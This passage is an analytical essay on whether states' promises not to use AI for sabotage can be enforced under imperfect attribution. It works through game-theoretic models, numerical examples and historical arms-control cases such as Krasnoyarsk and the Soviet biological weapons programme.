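If a single breach doesn't pay, a series of breaches doesn't pay either, so this condition is enough.

The important term is p − q, because the threat of losing the bargain deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes the loss more likely. If the restraining state were equally likely to blame the assuring state whether or not it had cheated, the right side would be zero, and any gain from cheating would be worth taking.

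Let δ = 0.9, v = 5 and g = 10, so a breach is worth two years of the bargain's ordinary benefits. These numbers and the probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates. The victim has a 70% chance of noticing the operation, a 40% chance of showing that the attacker used AI in a forbidden way, a 60% chance of identifying the state responsible, and a 50% chance of convincing others well enough for a response to follow. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so p is their product, 0.084.

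| Situation | p | q | Expected loss from cheating | Does the promise hold when g = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim must answer all four questions | 0.084 | 0 | 3.8 | No |
| Victim need not show AI use | 0.21 | 0 | 9.45 | No, narrowly |
| Opened logs also help to name the state | 0.315 | 0 | 14.2 | Yes |
| The same, with some false findings | 0.315 | 0.05 | 8.2 | No |

In the first case the assuring state would do best to cheat every year. That would be worth about 85 to it, compared with 50 for always keeping its word, and the bargain would still have a 42% chance of surviving ten years of annual breaches.

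In the second case, the promise bans effects such as blackouts, whatever tools cause them. The expected loss from cheating rises to 9.45, which is still slightly less than the gain. If the assuring state must also open its AI logs after an attack, and this raises the victim's chance of naming the responsible state from 60% to 90%, the expected loss is 14.2, which is more than the gain.

A 5% chance of a false finding each year is enough to undo this. False findings narrow the gap between p and q, and they make the bargain less worth protecting, because at that rate even an innocent state would expect to lose it after about 20 years. In the third case, the promise fails once q rises above about 3%. If q were 5%, the restraining state would have to raise p from 32% to 51% to restore deterrence. It therefore gains a great deal from investigating carefully before it accuses anyone.

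The result also depends heavily on how much the assuring state values the future. Patell and Guest warn that penalties may stop hurting a country once it becomes much stronger, and a state that expects to outgrow the bargain likewise has little reason to protect it. If δ were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the expected loss in the third case would fall from 14.2 to 6.3. Some breaches are too valuable to deter this way. Even with δ at 0.9, the assuring state would lose only 45 if the bargain were certain to end, so perfect proof would not stop it from causing a blackout that it thought was worth 60 in a war.

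Arms control theorists studied similar games during the Cold War. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, examined what sustains an agreement when verification is imperfect and no outsider enforces it. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) considered that verification can lower the value of cheating as well as raise the chance of detection. A restraining state can also lower that value on its own, for example by keeping manual controls at its substations so that a hacker could cause only a short power cut. If this reduced g from 10 to 9, the promise would hold in the second case without any better evidence.

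### Judging guilt from ambiguous clues

The chance of convincing others depends on how far the evidence should change a careful observer's mind. Suppose a government has recorded 100 suspicious incidents and thinks the assuring state caused 20 of them, while faults, criminals and other countries caused the other 80. Clues such as a tool associated with the assuring state's spies turn up in 80% of its operations but in only 20% of the other incidents. The government would find the clues in 16 of the 20 incidents the assuring state caused and in 16 of the other 80. If it finds them in a new incident, the chance that the assuring state caused it is therefore 50%.

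Now suppose that other hackers start imitating the assuring state, so that the clues turn up in 50% of the incidents it did not cause. The government would find the clues in 40 of those incidents and still in only 16 that the state did cause. The chance that the state was guilty when the clues were found would fall to 29%, which would benefit the state even though it had done nothing to hide its involvement.

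Imitation also means that the victim needs stronger additional evidence. To get from 50% to 90%, it would need an independent clue 9 times as common in guilty cases as in innocent ones, but to get from 29% to 90%, the clue would have to be about 23 times as common. A resemblance in code is unlikely to be that strong, but a matching entry in the attacker's own logs could be.

Better verification can make the evidence look weaker. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill points out that a reliable system gives inspectors more reason to trust a suspicious finding, but also more reason to doubt that anyone would have risked cheating. Suppose a new monitoring system picks up clues in 90% of guilty cases and only 10% of innocent ones, and deters so many attacks that the assuring state causes 5% of incidents instead of 20%. When the clues appear, the chance that the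 state is guilty is only 32%. Officials who judged the system by how conclusive its findings were might scrap it, although it had prevented most of the state's attacks.

### How better detection can lead to more attacks

A hacked government may have many suspects, unlike Cold War inspectors, who usually had one. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a single defender and several possible attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. Only the attacker itself knows how much it would gain. The defender sees an imperfect clue and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It benefits from punishing the attacker but is worse off if it punishes an innocent party. The attackers know how good the defender's detection is, but not exactly how keen it is to retaliate.

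The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian attack on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan. It can also misidentify the attacker, as US officials did in 1998 when three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into military networks. The officials initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

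In a model by Baliga and his co-authors, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. The defender suspects the aggressive one more, so the others are less likely to be blamed for their attacks. The danger the assuring state poses to the restraining state therefore depends partly on third countries. If a rival power hacks the restraining state every week, the assuring state can break its promise with less risk of being blamed. In an extension of the model that allows false flags, the most attractive countries to imitate are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. An assuring state with a long record of hacking and well-known tools would be a natural choice for anyone who wanted to wreck the bargain.

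Their most surprising result is that better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one example, the United States faces only North Korea and retaliates if it is at least 50% sure of an attack. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from retaliation. At first the US has one ambiguous clue, traffic from North Korean servers. This traffic appears in three quarters of attacks, but also in a quarter of the periods without one. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time.

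American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of attacks. This is conclusive evidence, so the US always retaliates when it finds the snippet. But when the US sees the traffic without the snippet, it now has more reason to suspect a false alarm. If North Korea still attacked a quarter of the time, the US would be only 40% sure of an attack when it saw traffic alone, and would stop retaliating in those cases. Retaliating only when the snippet is found would not deter North Korea, because it gains more from an attack than it loses from a one-in-four chance of punishment. In the new equilibrium, North Korea attacks a third of the time.

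Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender cannot tell who carried them out. In another invented example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israel's attacks and never mistakes the rest for Saudi ones. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure about attacks that look Israeli. It stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

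Better sensors can still help a restraining state. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks when identification stays equally accurate. The harmful cases arise because better evidence of some attacks makes the defender hesitate to respond to others. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) concludes from an earlier version of the model that governments should improve detection and identification together.

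A defender can also deter more attacks by committing in advance to a retaliation policy, but that policy should depend on the strength of the evidence rather than be tougher in every case. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, the best policy is to retaliate 75% of the time on strong evidence and never on weaker evidence. Without the commitment, the defender would retaliate half the time on either. A non-use assurance could include such a policy by listing the kinds of evidence that would justify each response. The restraining state would then find it harder to back down after a well-proved breach or to overreact to weak evidence, such as a server address.

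The list should not include too many mild responses. In the model, adding a milder punishment can weaken deterrence, because an uncertain defender will be tempted to choose it over a harsher one. A restraining state would most likely be tempted by a diplomatic protest. If the agreement let it answer a proved blackout with a protest, the assuring state could reasonably expect nothing worse.

### Attackers that have nothing to fear from blame

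Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would always gain by punishing an attacker it was sure about. That may be true of the United States, but a small country could lose badly by punishing a superpower. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, drop this assumption. In their "blame game", one state decides whether to attack another, and the victim decides whether to blame it. Blame hurts the attacker only if the attacker is vulnerable, and the victim may or may not know enough about the attack and the politics around it to tell whether that is so.

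An attacker that blame can't hurt attacks every time, however good the victim's evidence is. A well-informed victim then has to compare the harm from doing nothing, such as public anger, with the harm from making an accusation it can't back up. If the accusation would do more harm, the victim keeps quiet. The study gives the example of Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had bombed its nuclear facility, let alone blame Israel. Japan likewise did not directly accuse China of cutting off rare earth exports to force the release of a detained fishing-boat captain. Both governments knew who was responsible. Belgium behaved similarly after the GCHQ hack.

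If blame can hurt the attacker, even an uncertain victim has some power to deter it. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 30 if blamed. It will hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the victim knows enough to blame it with confidence. A restraining state may therefore get more protection from making the assuring state vulnerable to blame than from better forensic work.

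The blame game is simpler than most of the cases above. The victim always notices the attack and never deliberately blames a state it knows to be innocent. The two sides play once, with any later consequences included in the costs of blaming or staying silent. In the game, a state that cannot identify its attackers, and doubts that it could hurt them, is likely to become a victim, so it may decide to strike first. This is worrying for a lopsided bargain, because a restraining state in that position might secretly restart its AI programme before it had suffered any breach.

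Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study whether a defender could bluff about how hard it can hit back. The defender knows its own strength, but its one possible attacker does not. The defender can overstate or understate that strength without penalty, and nobody can check what it says. It also has only imperfect evidence of whether the attacker has struck.

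The defender cannot remain completely honest in this game, because if the attacker believed everything it said, it would sometimes do better by misrepresenting its strength. But a mixture of truth and bluff can still deter some attacks. In another equilibrium, the defender gains by luring the attacker into more attacks. The 2019 working paper *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* explains that more frequent attacks mean fewer mistaken retaliations, and that the defender can use its signals to draw attacks when it is best prepared. This result depends on the assumption that retaliating brings the defender a real benefit.

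Bluffing would work poorly for a restraining state. A useful bluff requires fairly good attribution, which such a state may lack. It also requires the attacker to be unsure of the defender's strength, but inspectors would regularly confirm that a restraining state had no frontier AI. If the restraining state hinted at a secret reserve of AI-built cyber weapons, the assuring state could accuse it of violating its own side of the bargain. Even a real reserve might not last, since using a cyber weapon can make it useless, as Welburn and colleagues point out in a summary of their work.

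### "After Detection—What?"

In 1960, while negotiators were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, and developed it in a Foreign Affairs article of January 1961, "After Detection—What?"

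*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's article and quotes it at length. Iklé expected a violator to look for ways to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to its violation. He put little faith in world opinion because people soon forget. He also thought the injured country might hesitate to impose sanctions that endangered long-term policies it valued more.

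In March 1935, for example, Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Nobody needed to prove the breaches, because he had announced them himself. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the treaty allowed.

The United States got a better result over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not permit such a radar there. The Soviet Union denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. By then the US had said that it would not sign a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviets dealt with the problem. It could hold out for so long because it had its own nuclear arsenal and Moscow wanted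 the new treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines both cases, along with Iraq and North Korea, as a historical answer to Iklé.

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have been in without the agreement. They deter poorly, because a country that cheats gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé described this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never made the agreement. He warned that this would require a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

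In the repeated model, ending the bargain is a restorative measure, because the assuring state loses the future benefits of the other's restraint but suffers no further penalty. Suppose it also faced a penalty whenever the victim proved a breach. If the victim had to answer all four questions, the penalty would have to be worth at least 74, or nearly 15 years of the bargain's benefits, to make the promise hold. If the victim did not have to show that the attacker used AI, a penalty of about 2.6 would be enough. A modest penalty can therefore make up for slightly weak evidence, but very weak evidence would require a larger penalty than any small country could impose.

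The Stimson Center (2025) makes a similar point about hacking, arguing that deterrence depends mainly on political resolve rather than technology. Companies can help trace attacks, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. This advice suits the United States better than a restraining state, which could be fully willing to respond but have very few ways to do so.

### What a restraining state could threaten

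The restraining state's most direct threat is to restart its frontier AI programme, but this may be slow. After ten years of restraint, it would have lost researchers to other countries and fallen behind on chips. If it took four years to become a serious competitor again, the assuring state would keep most of the benefits of the bargain in the meantime. In the third case in the table, a four-year delay reduces the expected loss from 14.2 to 9.3, and the promise fails. With a three-year delay, the expected loss is 10.3, which is just enough for the promise to hold.

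The restraining state would therefore want to keep trained researchers and a plan for buying chips. The assuring state would probably object, because a country that could restart quickly could also cheat quickly. Negotiators might settle on a reserve that inspectors can see, such as chips sealed in a neutral country and returned to the restraining state if an investigating body found a breach.

Some countries have leverage outside AI. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and other small states host military bases or mine scarce metals. Such a state could write a specific reprisal into the agreement. A country without such assets could ask for a deposit. The assuring state would put money, or debts that the restraining state owes it, under the control of a third party, which would hand them over after a finding of breach. The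 restraining state would not need any power to collect the penalty itself. But the assuring state would lose the deposit if it were wrongly found in breach, so it would insist on strong evidence.

Several restraining states could deter cheating better together. Suppose three of them made the same bargain with the assuring state, each bargain was worth 5 a year to it, and all three would leave if any one proved a breach. Even with p at only 0.084, cheating against one of them would carry an expected loss of 11.3, enough to deter a gain of 10. Cheating against all three at once would gain 30, but the victims would have three chances to prove a breach. If those chances were independent, the expected loss would be 31.2.

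The other two might not leave. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian states cared little about Iraq's. Countries seldom make sacrifices over cheating that doesn't endanger them. A blackout in one restraining state might alarm the others, because the same malware could work on their grids, but covert propaganda in a language they don't speak probably wouldn't alarm them.

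### Whether an unprovable promise is worth having

The restraining state may get none of this and have only a promise whose breaches it could almost never prove. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977) divides agreements without verification into two kinds: those between parties that trust each other enough, and those whose violations would be so obvious or so unimportant that checking seems unnecessary. A non-use assurance between wary states is neither kind, but there are reasons to think it would still restrain the assuring state somewhat.

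A promise can change the rules inside the government that makes it, even if no foreign government can prove a breach. If a legislature turns the promise into law, military lawyers have to review operations against it, and an officer who receives an unlawful order has grounds to refuse. In 1976, after Congress had investigated American plots to kill foreign leaders, President Gerald Ford issued an order banning political assassination by US government employees. His successors kept the ban, and officials have had to take it into account ever since, but they have interpreted it narrowly. For example, the Trump administration maintained that killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 was lawful self-defence. A non-use assurance could be interpreted narrowly too, because the lawyers interpreting it would work for the state that wanted to get around it.

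Leaks give the assuring state another reason for caution. When the victim has to answer all four questions, the expected loss from a breach is only 3.8. A 50% chance that a leak will reveal the breach after ten years and end the bargain raises the expected loss to about 11, which is enough to deter a gain of 10. However, this calculation assumes that leaders care about what happens in ten years and that people will still be angry by then. The leader who orders a breach will often have left office. The Pentagon suffered no known penalty when Reuters revealed its campaign against Chinese vaccines three years after it ended, which supports Iklé's view of world opinion.

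Unproved accusations can also damage an assuring state's reputation. In the second case in the table, the promise failed by only 0.55, so a 30% chance that a breach would lead to rumours causing a loss of 2 would be enough to make the promise hold. The loss would be greatest for a state that wanted to make similar bargains with others. Innocent states also face rumours, however, so rumours deter breaches only if a breach makes them more likely.

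Reputation works best when everyone can see whether a state has kept its word. In a later article, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Fred Iklé on the Second Nuclear Age*, Iklé argued that the record of not using nuclear weapons since 1945 was sturdier than the theory of deterrence because it was "concrete and unambiguous". Each year without a nuclear attack strengthens that record. Ten years with no apparent breach of a non-use assurance would be harder to interpret, since the state might have kept its promise or might have hidden its breaches.

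The strongest objection to an unprovable promise is that it can make the country that relies on it less safe. The Soviet Union promised to give up germ weapons in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments suspected a breach, but they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Defenders of unverified promises hope that leakers will expose breaches, and Pasechnik did expose this one, but only 17 years after the treaty was signed.

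Critics of later arms treaties worried that such promises would make the honest side complacent. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained in the 1980s that quarrels over Soviet violations distracted Americans from the state of their own forces after two decades of arms control. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that supporters of the 1970s treaties had wrongly assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating. Both were hostile to the treaties and may have exaggerated the complacency, but a government that has given up a lot in return for a promise will want to believe that the other side is keeping it.

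Complacency could cancel the benefit of a promise. Suppose that without a promise the restraining state has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would do 100 units of damage, so its expected loss is 10. An unprovable promise reduces the chance to 6%, and the expected loss to 6. If the government then cuts its spending on backups and security, so that an attack would do 200 units of damage, the expected loss rises to 12. The government keeps the full benefit only if it goes on preparing for attacks as it would have without the promise.

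A restraining state should also be open with its public about how weak the promise is. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) similarly advised American officials to admit when they cannot effectively verify an arms control agreement, though they can still pursue it if it serves the country's interests. In this case the promise would be worth 4 units a year to a careful restraining state, which might justify a short pause in AI development but hardly a permanent one.

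Short pauses also make it easier to leave. If the bargain lapsed every year unless both sides renewed it, the restraining state could leave on its own private judgement, without convincing anyone else. If the promise also banned sabotage whether or not it used AI, the restraining state would only have to notice the operation and satisfy itself about who was responsible, which would raise p to 0.42. But private suspicion is more often wrong. If it led the state to leave an honest partner 5% of the time, the expected loss from cheating would be 11.5 and the promise would hold. At 10%, the expected loss would be 7.6, and the assuring state would do better to cheat.
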